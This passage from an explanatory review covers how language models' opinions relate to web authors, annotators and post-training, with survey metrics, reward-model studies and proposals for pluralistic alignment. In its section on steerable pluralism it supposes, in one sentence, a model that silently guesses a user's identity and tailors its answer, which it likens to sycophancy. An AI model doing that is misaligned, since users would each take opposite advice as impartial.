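The resemblance is also loose. Over half of the InstructGPT contractors described themselves as Southeast Asian and only about 17% were American, while Pew surveyed only people in the United States. Hardly any contractors were over 65, and the tuned models matched people over 65 poorly, but so did the base models, which had no annotators. If text-davinci-003 had taken on one group's outlook, that group should match it best on most topics. Averaged over traits such as religion and income, the same group matched it best on 57.5% of topics,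 compared with 56.2% for the base model davinci. On questions about religion, text-davinci-003 was closest to conservatives, although it was generally liberal.

Part of the shift may come from the shape of the model's answers. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that people on low incomes had the most evenly spread answers of any income group. Suppose that a poorer and a richer group have the same favourite option, but the richer group agrees on it more:

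| Model's distribution | Poorer group (35/30/20/15) | Richer group (50/30/15/5) |
|---|---|---|
| 25/25/25/25 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 100/0/0/0 | 0.62 | 0.75 |

On OpinionQA's measure, the model that spreads its answers evenly seems to represent the poorer group, and the model that gives only one answer seems to represent the richer group, even though both groups prefer the same option. A model could therefore appear to shift toward richer people's views simply by becoming more certain. This is a less convincing explanation for the political shift, because liberals and conservatives often prefer different answers.

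### Collapse onto one answer

Text-davinci-003 had come to give one option a probability above 0.99 on most questions, and its approval rating for Joe Biden was over 99%. To see whose views its answers reflected, Santurkar and colleagues sharpened each political group's opinion distribution until nearly all the weight was on the group's most common answer. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003's answers closely matched the sharpened distributions for liberals and moderates, which was not true of any other model they tested.

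A model can match a group's most common answer without matching its distribution of opinions. Suppose 80% of liberals and 55% of moderates approve of a president, and a model approves 99% of the time. The model matches the most common answer of both groups, but its approval rate is 19 points too high for liberals and 44 points too high for moderates. A researcher who recorded only the most common answer would conclude that the model represented both groups perfectly.

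The annotators are unlikely to have been 99% in agreement either, since any two of the InstructGPT contractors agreed on the better answer only about 73% of the time. The mathematics of training on a reward helps explain how a model can end up more certain than the people who judged its answers. Reward models usually assume that

probability of preferring A to B = exp(reward of A) ÷ (exp(reward of A) + exp(reward of B)).

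If 60% of annotators prefer answer A, its reward is higher than B's by ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.41. Developers then train the assistant to earn high rewards, with a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the ideal result of this training. Each answer's new probability is proportional to

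old probability × exp(β × reward),

where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. If the starting model chose A 60% of the time, it would now choose A this often:

| Annotators who prefer A | β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 69% | 84% | 99% |
| 40% | 50% | 31% | 3% |

With a strong penalty (β = 1), the result is a compromise between the starting model and the annotators. With a weak penalty (β = 10), the annotators' most common view almost completely replaces the web authors' views, whichever view the starting model expressed most often, and the 40% of annotators who disagreed have almost no influence.

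This calculation assumes that annotators choose between answers that take opposite sides. If both answers take the same side, or neither takes one, the annotators' choices reveal little about their opinions.

### Which stage changes opinions

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, tracked language models' opinions through post-training to see which stage changes them. They trained four base models (Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion), first by supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations and then on preference comparisons.

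At intervals during training, the researchers asked each model 550 open questions on 11 topics, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?" They collected five answers to each question and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 100 answers and agreed with 92% of GPT-4o's judgements.

The demonstrations changed the models' stances quickly. When Bhatia and colleagues trained the smaller Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38. Nearly all of this change came in the first 9% of training. With Alpaca, a set of AI-written demonstrations, the probability of a neutral answer rose by only 0.01 and that of a supportive answer by 0.15.

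These changes reflected the stances in the demonstrations. Among the examples related to the test questions, 72.3% of WildChat's were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. The researchers did not choose either dataset to teach opinions, and people use both mainly to teach models to follow instructions.

The preference comparisons generally had less effect. Bhatia and colleagues tried Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and two other methods: PPO, which uses a reward model, and SimPO, which does without one, as DPO does. After training on a public dataset called UltraFeedback, the probability of a neutral answer changed as follows:

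| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate change | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

Bhatia and colleagues describe these changes as minimal. That seems fair for abortion but an understatement for climate change, where a fall of 0.24 is more than half the size of WildChat's effect on immigration.

The researchers suspected that preference training had little effect because the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets mostly take the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. To test this, they had another model write a supportive and an opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, then labelled the same side as preferred throughout. When they labelled the supportive answers as preferred, DPO raised support for immigration by 0.53, SimPO raised it by 0.15, and PPO left it unchanged.

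They attribute PPO's result to its penalty for departing from the starting model. Weakening the penalty allowed larger changes, as the formula predicts. Preference judgements can therefore change a model's opinions considerably if the answers being compared differ in stance and the training method allows large changes. In standard datasets, the answers seldom differ in stance.

The study is more informative about training stages than about human annotators, because AI models wrote the answers in WildChat and Alpaca and made the judgements in UltraFeedback. In the WildChat experiment, the Llama model picked up the neutrality of GPT-3.5, which had written that dataset's answers. That neutrality may have come from OpenAI's annotators, its written policies, or both.

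Some evidence suggests that demonstrations also matter more than later training stages in much larger models. In 2026, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind trained the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only on demonstrations. These models behaved very similarly to the finished products on tests of refusals, unsafe answers and cheating at programming tasks. The team had expected the later stages to matter more. They did not test political or moral opinions, and they caution against applying the result to other companies' models.

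### What reward models keep from pretraining

Annotators' preferences usually reach an assistant through a reward model, which developers build from an existing language model. Christian and colleagues found that the reward model keeps some of that language model's values.

They studied ten leading open reward models based on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They gave each model prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had it score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as an answer. They then looked at two groups of words that psychologists use. Agency words, such as "success" and "freedom", concern individual goals, while communion words, such as "love" and "friends", concern relationships.

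Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than Gemma-based models did. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which the researchers call a medium effect. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, as one would expect if the models responded to the words' meaning. The pretrained versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B already showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave to these words.

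Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the Llama and Gemma assistants, with identical settings and data, to rule out differences in annotators' preferences as the cause. After 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two had narrowed but not closed, and most of the narrowing happened in the first third of training. In further runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from another dataset, the gap largely disappeared after roughly 100,000. Reward models based on Qwen still differed from those based on Llama and Gemma at that point.

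Developers who collect fewer comparisons than this may get a reward model whose values depend partly on which base model they chose. When they use it to train an assistant, pretraining can influence the assistant twice, through the base model it starts from and through the reward model's scores.

The values that persist may not be those of web authors as a whole. Llama and Gemma both learned largely from web text but differ in their preference between freedom and love, so at least one must differ from web authors' average preference. The test also covers only single words, so a model's preference for "freedom" over "love" does not show its position on gun laws.

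*Reward Model Perspectives* tested seven open reward models directly on political and social questions from OpinionQA, converting the scores they gave each answer into an opinion distribution. The models were closest to people from the American South with less formal education. If annotators' opinions had shaped them, one might have expected them to match liberal graduates, as OpenAI's assistants did.

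The Southern result might reflect what the reward models learned from web text, or their answers might just be nearly uniform. They matched people with incomes under $30,000 especially well, as did the base models that answered nearly uniformly. The study did not compare each group's score with the score that uniform answers would get, so the Southern result is weak evidence about anyone's views. Describing a group in the prompt had little effect on how well the reward models matched it.

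### Playing a person and describing a group

Post-training could also make a model less able to express the range of views it learned from web authors. *Emulate or Estimate?* (August 2026) tested this with matched pairs of base and post-trained models, which makes the effect of post-training easier to isolate. It used 59 questions on economic issues that Pew put to Americans in 2019, and asked the models about US adults in general and six groups, including Democrats, Republicans and Protestants.

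For emulation, the researchers wrote each question as part of an interview and collected 100 free-text answers from each model, without showing it the options. A language model then matched each answer to an option, agreeing with a human judge 74% of the time. For estimation, they asked for the percentage of people who would choose each option. The average total variation from people's real answers, where lower is better, was:

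| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The base models were better at emulation in every pair, while the post-trained models were better at estimation in the two larger pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best estimates, with an error of 0.142. These results fit Hu and colleagues' finding that post-training helps models predict answers when people agree but makes their predictions worse when people are divided.

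The base models had an advantage, but they were still not accurate. Their emulation was about as good as the uniform baseline, which gives every option the same probability and scored 0.271. They did clearly better than the baseline on the Wasserstein distance, so their wrong answers tended to be close to the right ones.

The post-trained models' main problem was repetition. By one measure of shared word pairs, their answers were 8 to 14 times as similar to one another as the base models' answers, even though the researchers raised the temperature to encourage variety. Under the persona selection account, this may be because the model is playing an assistant who is playing a Democrat. The researchers note that post-training may simply make a model's outputs less varied, which would explain the repetition without personas.

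In their simulations, base models typically reduced the differences between groups' answers to about 70% of their real size, while post-trained models roughly doubled them. Base models were also better at reproducing which pairs of groups were furthest apart.

The base models' 70% figure may be too high. They gave only about 80 usable answers per question, and two groups with identical views would appear about 10 points apart in samples of that size. Some of the differences the models seemed to preserve could therefore be noise.

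The exaggerated differences are hard to explain as the annotators' views taking over. If a model answered as its annotators would, its answers should be similar whichever group the prompt named. These models instead gave caricatures of each group, which suggests that they retain a great deal of information about group differences but express those differences too strongly. Their accurate estimates also show that post-training leaves much of this information intact.

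The larger Olmo model was better at estimation and worse at emulation than the smaller one, both before and after post-training. When the prompt named no group, the base models' interview answers were in effect their default opinions, and the larger model's were slightly further from those of US adults (0.253 compared with 0.236). These results compare only two model sizes. A supplementary test of Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters found that base models were better emulators at every size. The 8-billion-parameter base model did best, while the 14-billion one gave almost uniform answers. That test used letter probabilities, so a preference for certain answer positions may explain the drop at 14 billion.

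### Whether larger models fit annotators better

Larger reward models are somewhat better at predicting which answers people prefer. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) found that accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of model size. However, the crowdworkers in that study chose the more helpful or more harmful of two replies. A model could predict such choices by recognising clear and accurate writing, without learning the crowdworkers' views on subjects such as taxes.

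Newer results suggest that the benefit of size is small. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. They counted the answer with more net votes as the preferred one. More training made the models better at spotting flawed answers but not at predicting subjective preferences. The 72-billion-parameter model was not noticeably better at predicting those preferences than the 7-billion one until the researchers adjusted for answer length and formatting.

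They also trained models on standard preference datasets and tested how often they could pick the answer that users of Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots, had preferred. These accuracies include the adjustment for style and come from models without the StackExchange training:

| Training comparisons | 7 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 (about 7,000) | 63.3% | 64.8% |
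| UltraFeedback (about 100,000) | 63.2% | 65.1% |
| RLHFlow (about 800,000) | 66.2% | 68.1% |

Guessing would give 50%, so a tenfold increase in model size added at most two points to an advantage over guessing of 13 to 16 points. Disagreement between people limits how high these figures can go.

Another of the researchers' experiments suggests that such tests measure little about opinion. A model trained only on votes from StackExchange's mathematics board predicted Chatbot Arena users' choices as well as one trained on votes from the whole network (62.9% compared with 62.8%). Votes on proofs presumably reveal what people consider a good explanation, but very little about their politics.

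Larger models can match annotators' views less closely than smaller ones if the annotators did not supply the training signal. *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023) tested reward models trained to recognise particular traits from written principles. As these models got larger, their judgements of which replies were harmless agreed less with crowdworkers' judgements. Larger models may fit their training signal more closely, whether it comes from annotators or from a company's principles.

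The evidence on political opinion is very limited. Besides training their own truthfulness models, Fulay and colleagues tested three public reward models trained on standard preference data. All three scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones on average, and the gap was wider in the larger models. But the three models also differed in their training data and methods, and any of these differences could have produced the trend, as with the seven assistants that Exler and colleagues compared.

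Larger truthfulness models usually leaned further left too, but that lean cannot have come from annotators' preferences, because those models learned from true and false statements instead. Christian and colleagues did not test political values, but their findings make pretraining a plausible source.

OpinionQA also tested text-ada-001 and text-davinci-001, early tuned versions of OpenAI's smallest and largest GPT-3 models. Both scored 0.707 with conservatives, but the larger one scored 0.715 with liberals and the smaller one 0.696. A preference for particular answer letters could easily produce this difference of 0.019 between two models, though its direction is what one would expect if larger models absorbed more of the views of young, educated annotators.

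Larger models might also hold on to their pretrained values more strongly. Christian and colleagues compared all 21 combinations of seven Llama 3 assistants and three Gemma 2 assistants, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Llama favoured "freedom" and Gemma favoured "love" in every combination, and the gap generally widened with size. To measure the gap, they calculated for each word

½ × (*p* + *q*) × (ln *q* − ln *p*),

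where *p* is the probability that Gemma gives the word and *q* is Llama's.

This score can move further from zero even if the models' relative preferences stay the same. If Gemma gives "love" a probability of 50% and Llama gives it 25%, the score is −0.26. If larger versions give it 90% and 45%, the ratio is still two to one, but the score is −0.47. Larger assistants may simply concentrate more of their probability on a few words. The comparison by size also used only one prompt, so it is weak evidence that larger models would be harder for annotators to change.

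In a direct test, researchers could survey the annotators, have them compare answers that take opposite sides, train models of several sizes on those comparisons, and measure each model's distance from the annotators' opinion distribution. The survey should be the easiest step, since only about 40 contractors worked on InstructGPT.

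## What the findings imply for whose values are aligned

Researchers call a model aligned when it acts on human intentions and values. People's values differ, so the findings on scale raise a worry about whose values a larger model would act on:

1. Larger models reproduce more faithfully the views of the people who wrote or judged their data.
2. Those people are not the same as the people whom the models affect.
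3. Unless developers correct for this, making models larger therefore gives more influence to people who write a great deal online, or whom companies hire to judge answers.

The evidence that larger models better match the views of the people who wrote their training data is weak, because nobody has tested this directly. But the concern about whose values models reflect doesn't depend entirely on that evidence. If models of every size lean equally toward the views of people who write often, the lean still matters, and it matters more as more people rely on the models. If a model's opinions come mostly from post-training, a few dozen annotators and the staff who instruct them may have more influence than millions of web authors, and this smaller group is hardly more representative.

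### The people whom models affect

Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, divide the people with a stake in a model into data workers, developers, users and indirect stakeholders. Data workers include annotators and the people who wrote the web text that developers collected, often without the writers' knowledge. Indirect stakeholders don't use the model but are affected by it. For example, when a doctor uses a model to write up clinical notes, the patient may never have written any of its training text, judged its answers or typed a prompt.

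Models' answers are closer to some people's views than to others'. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, gave ten commercial models 47 questions from the European Social Survey, which 50,116 people in 30 countries answered in 2023 and 2024. They asked each question 20 times and took the model's most common answer. A person's score on a question was

1 − (distance between the person's answer and the model's ÷ number of options).

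People who were richer, more educated or less religious scored higher on average. The people most comfortable on their household income scored 0.0385 higher than the least comfortable, about a fifth of one step on a five-option question. The gap between Sweden, the best-matched country, and Bulgaria, the worst, was 0.0896.

These differences are modest, but they may understate the problem because Wightman and colleagues left out eight questions that at least one model never answered. Most of those questions were about controversial topics or particular institutions.

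The results only partly fit the idea that models take their views from web authors. People who spend the most time online had above-average scores, as we would expect if they had written more of the training text. But people who spend little or no time online also scored above average, and people on farms or in the countryside were closer to the models than people in cities. Neither group is likely to have written an unusually large share of the web.

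### Steering a model toward other groups

One reply to the worry is that larger models are better at simulating many groups, so people can ask for whichever perspective they want. On this view, a model's default opinions don't matter much.

This works for users who know about the default and change it. Most people probably just ask their question. The doctor's patient has no prompt to edit. Simulation also improves much more for some populations than for others.

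Naming a culture may also bring out the views of only some of its members. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) recruited over 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, who described both their own values and those they thought their community expected. In nearly all the cultures, the values of simulated people were closer to those participants thought their community expected than to the participants' own.

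The simulations also tended to match adults aged 18 to 44 better than older adults. In Singapore, they matched Chinese, Indian and Malay participants better than smaller groups such as Eurasians. Adding demographic details to the prompt did not remove these differences. A user who asks for a Singaporean view may therefore get something closer to what Singaporeans think other Singaporeans believe.

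Groups within a culture differed from each other almost as much as the cultures did (0.306 versus 0.354 on the study's measure). Wightman and colleagues similarly found that country alone explained about as much of the variation in people's scores as 15 other traits combined, including age, education and religion. A prompt that names only a country therefore leaves out much of the variation between people.

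### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe three ways for a model to take account of disagreement:

- **Distributional pluralism:** the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.
- **Overton pluralism:** the model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time.
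- **Steerable pluralism:** the model answers from a perspective that someone specifies.

Suppose users ask whether the law should let doctors help terminally ill patients die. In their country, 65% of people say yes, 30% say no, and 5% say doctors should decide without consulting the patient.

A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer about as often as people in a chosen population would. If 1,000 people ask it the same question about end-of-life care, about 650 are told yes, 300 are told no, and 50 are told that the patient's wishes don't matter. These totals match the country's views, but each user gets one randomly chosen opinion and isn't told that people disagree. This would be useful to a pollster testing a questionnaire, but not to someone whose mother is dying. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that such a model would repeat harmful views in proportion to their popularity,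 and suggest limiting it to reasonable answers. They also ask which population a general assistant like ChatGPT should match.

An Overton pluralistic model would give every user the main arguments on both sides, but someone has to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it or if a significant part of the population agrees with it. They propose polling people and setting a minimum level of support. On assisted dying, a 10% threshold would exclude the view that doctors should decide alone, and a 35% threshold would also exclude opposition to the practice.

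A model that presents several views can create a false balance between a strong position and a weak one, though it could reduce this by reporting how much support each has. An earlier system produced answers with several views by combining a general model with several models trained for particular communities. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) instead trains a single small model to do this.

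A steerably pluralistic model would give a Catholic view of assisted dying to a user who asked for one. If the model instead guessed that a user was Catholic and adapted its answer without saying so, two people could get opposite advice on the same question and each believe it was impartial. This would be hard to distinguish from sycophancy. Developers also have to choose which perspectives users may request, since few would want to offer every bigoted view.

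Opinion surveys mostly test distributional pluralism, meaning whether a model's answers match the distribution of answers in a population. An assistant that always explains both sides of an argument could serve its users well and still do badly on a multiple-choice survey, where it can only answer with a single letter.

### Why a survey match is a poor goal

Even a perfect match with a population can be undesirable, because majorities can be wrong. Most Americans once opposed interracial marriage, and a model that matched their views would have produced answers opposing it. A perfect match would also reproduce prejudices that only a minority of people hold. If 20% of a country's people would object to a neighbour of another religion, a perfectly matched model would give that answer in one out of five conversations on the subject, sometimes to a person of that religion.

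Santurkar and colleagues call their measure a probe, and it makes more sense as a probe than as a target. If a model matched older people's views poorly, for example, developers would have a reason to find out why. The cause might be a prejudice that the model doesn't share or a concern that its developers never considered, and only the overlooked concern would be a reason to change the model.

Survey answers also poorly predict what people want in a particular situation. Yao and colleagues had participants complete a standard values questionnaire and then rank the values that mattered in concrete cases. About 53% of the time, the questionnaire correctly predicted which of two values a person would rank higher, compared with 50% for guessing.

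People's priorities changed with the subject. Averaged over the four cultures, participants put more weight on conformity than on self-direction in questions about law and rights, but three times as much on self-direction in questions about personal life choices. The accuracy figure may be too low, because a language model translated people's chosen values into the questionnaire's categories, and its mistakes would push the result toward 50%. Still, a developer who matched a country's questionnaire answers would know little about how its people would want a model to advise a daughter thinking of moving abroad.

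A single score can also hide conflicts between communities. *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* makes this argument about the size of datasets rather than the number of parameters:

1. A measure of quality depends on whose data researchers use to calculate it.
2. Larger datasets cover more communities.
3. Communities can disagree about what makes an answer good.
4. The larger the dataset, the greater the risk that one measure fails to suit all of them.

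People disagree here about the measure itself, whereas the familiar complaint that a model is less accurate for some groups relies on a measure everyone accepts. The paper gives the example of fairness tests based on American anti-discrimination law, which may overlook caste in India.

Suppose four-fifths of a model's testers like blunt advice and the rest like deferential advice. If the share of blunt answers rises from 50% to 90%, the share of testers who get what they like rises from 50% to 74%. Average satisfaction would improve, even though the share in the smaller group falls from 50% to 10%.

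The argument is conceptual and doesn't establish that larger datasets have made models worse for any community. But it does mean that anyone who says larger models are better aligned should say by whose standard.

### Changing the training text

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites Kasirzadeh's distinction between how developers define a value such as fairness and who gets to define it. The main remedies for unrepresentative models give different people the power to define values.

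One remedy is to train on more text from the population the model should represent. Sorensen and colleagues expect this to work because pretraining teaches a model the distribution of its training text, but they did not test it. Chu and colleagues' experiment with news outlets makes it plausible, since training on different text changed a model's answers.

However, giving everyone an equal say would be difficult. In the earlier example with ten heavy writers, developers would have to give everyone else's text 81 times as much weight. If they did this by repeating the text, the model might memorise much of it. People who wrote nothing would have no influence, and developers would still decide which groups to favour and by how much.

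### Recruiting different annotators

Hiring a more representative group of annotators gives the public more power only if developers let the annotators' judgements stand. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators. They can extend the developers' judgement to cases the developers have no time to consider. They can provide evidence, either about facts or about what the public thinks. Or they can have authority to settle a question because they represent the public.

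InstructGPT's annotators mainly extended the judgement of OpenAI's researchers, who generally turned away applicants whose labels matched the researchers' less than 75% of the time. A representative group would make little sense in this role, because the annotators' job is to reproduce what the developers think. Coyne also warns that a company could advertise its annotators' independence while keeping control, and so appear less responsible for the results than it is.

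The PRISM project came closer to letting people judge for themselves. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples matched to the British and American censuses. The participants held 8,011 conversations, many about their values or controversial subjects, with 21 language models. They rated up to four models' answers to their opening message, without guidelines on what made an answer good.

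Kirk and colleagues then tested how much the choice of judges matters. They repeatedly drew small groups from the American sample, found the model that each group rated highest, and measured how well other people liked it. Groups of 10 or 20 were more likely than groups of 100 to pick a model that the wider sample disliked. Groups of 100 men generally picked models that were worse for the whole sample than those picked by representative groups of 100.

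Groups of 100 white people, however, picked models that suited the whole sample better on average than those picked by representative groups. These choices left non-white participants worse off, which is the kind of conflict that *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* describes. A developer who looked only at the average would have preferred the all-white panel.

No model satisfied everyone. When the most popular model was among the four opening answers, American participants chose it first only 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The experiment involved choosing among finished models, so training a new model on each group's ratings could have a larger or smaller effect. The participants were also all English speakers recruited online, and white, Western and educated people were still overrepresented in the full sample.

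A more serious problem is that ratings may reveal little about values. Yao and colleagues used a language model to classify the reasons PRISM participants gave for their preferences in conversations about values or controversies. Only 11.4% of the comments mentioned agreement with the answer's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% mentioned factual accuracy. Agreement was no more common (10.4%) when the values expressed in the two answers differed most. People may not always mention agreement when it influences them, but a developer who trained on these ratings would mostly learn what different people find helpful.

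Some judgements may not reflect a stable preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often make up an opinion on the spot when asked for one. When they removed the annotators with the most inconsistent answers from two sets of human feedback, the majority verdict on harmfulness reversed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Developers who remove inconsistent annotators to get cleaner data can therefore also change whose views the data represent.

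*Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026) analyses human feedback as a kind of survey and finds that current practice falls short of survey standards. Developers often don't properly define which population their annotators are supposed to represent or what the ratings measure. The paper also compares the process to content moderation, because companies tell annotators in advance what good behaviour is and then filter out or average away their disagreements. It concludes from OpenAI's public documents from 2017 onward that companies disclose too little for outsiders to evaluate whose values a model reflects.

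### Simulating a citizens' assembly

In a citizens' assembly, members of the public chosen by lot discuss a contested issue and reach a recommendation. Mazeika and colleagues simulated such an assembly and tried to give a model its preferences. They took profiles of people from US census data, used a language model to generate each person's preferences between pairs of outcomes, and trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 assistant to choose each outcome as often as the simulated citizens did.

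The assistant's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6% on test questions, and its political bias visibly decreased. This is good evidence that developers can move a model toward a chosen set of preferences and that the change carries over to new questions.

It is much weaker evidence that the public would approve of the result, because no citizens took part. The model simulated their opinions, and simulated people tend to disagree with each other far less than real people do. Any shared bias in how language models portray Americans would pass into the trained assistant. Asking a real assembly some of the same questions would show how large this problem is.

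### Writing principles down

Developers can also write down the values they want a model to have. A small group at Anthropic decides most of the content of its constitution for Claude. The constitution is better in one respect than private instructions to annotators, because anyone can read its principles and object to them.

In constitutional AI, a language model judges answers by such principles, and the developers' preferences enter through the choice of principles. But as Coyne points out, the model has to work out what the words mean from its pretraining data, so web authors can again influence the result through how they use words like "harmful" and "respectful". If larger models learn those uses more accurately, scale could bring a model closer to web authors' views even when the developers have written down their own.

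Coyne reports early studies in which AI feedback roughly matched or beat human feedback on standard tests. Those tests measure performance rather than whose values a model has. The closest evidence on values is the earlier finding that larger reward models trained on principles agreed less with crowdworkers.

A variation called Collective Constitutional AI has a representative outside group choose the principles. This gives the group more authority than annotators usually have, but the model still interprets the principles and the company still decides whether to adopt them.

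Coyne recommends using different methods for different questions. A developer could have doctors check the accuracy of medical advice, for example, and poll the public to find out what people consider offensive. A representative group could have the final say on how an assistant should discuss assisted dying, but only if the company agreed in advance to accept answers it disliked.
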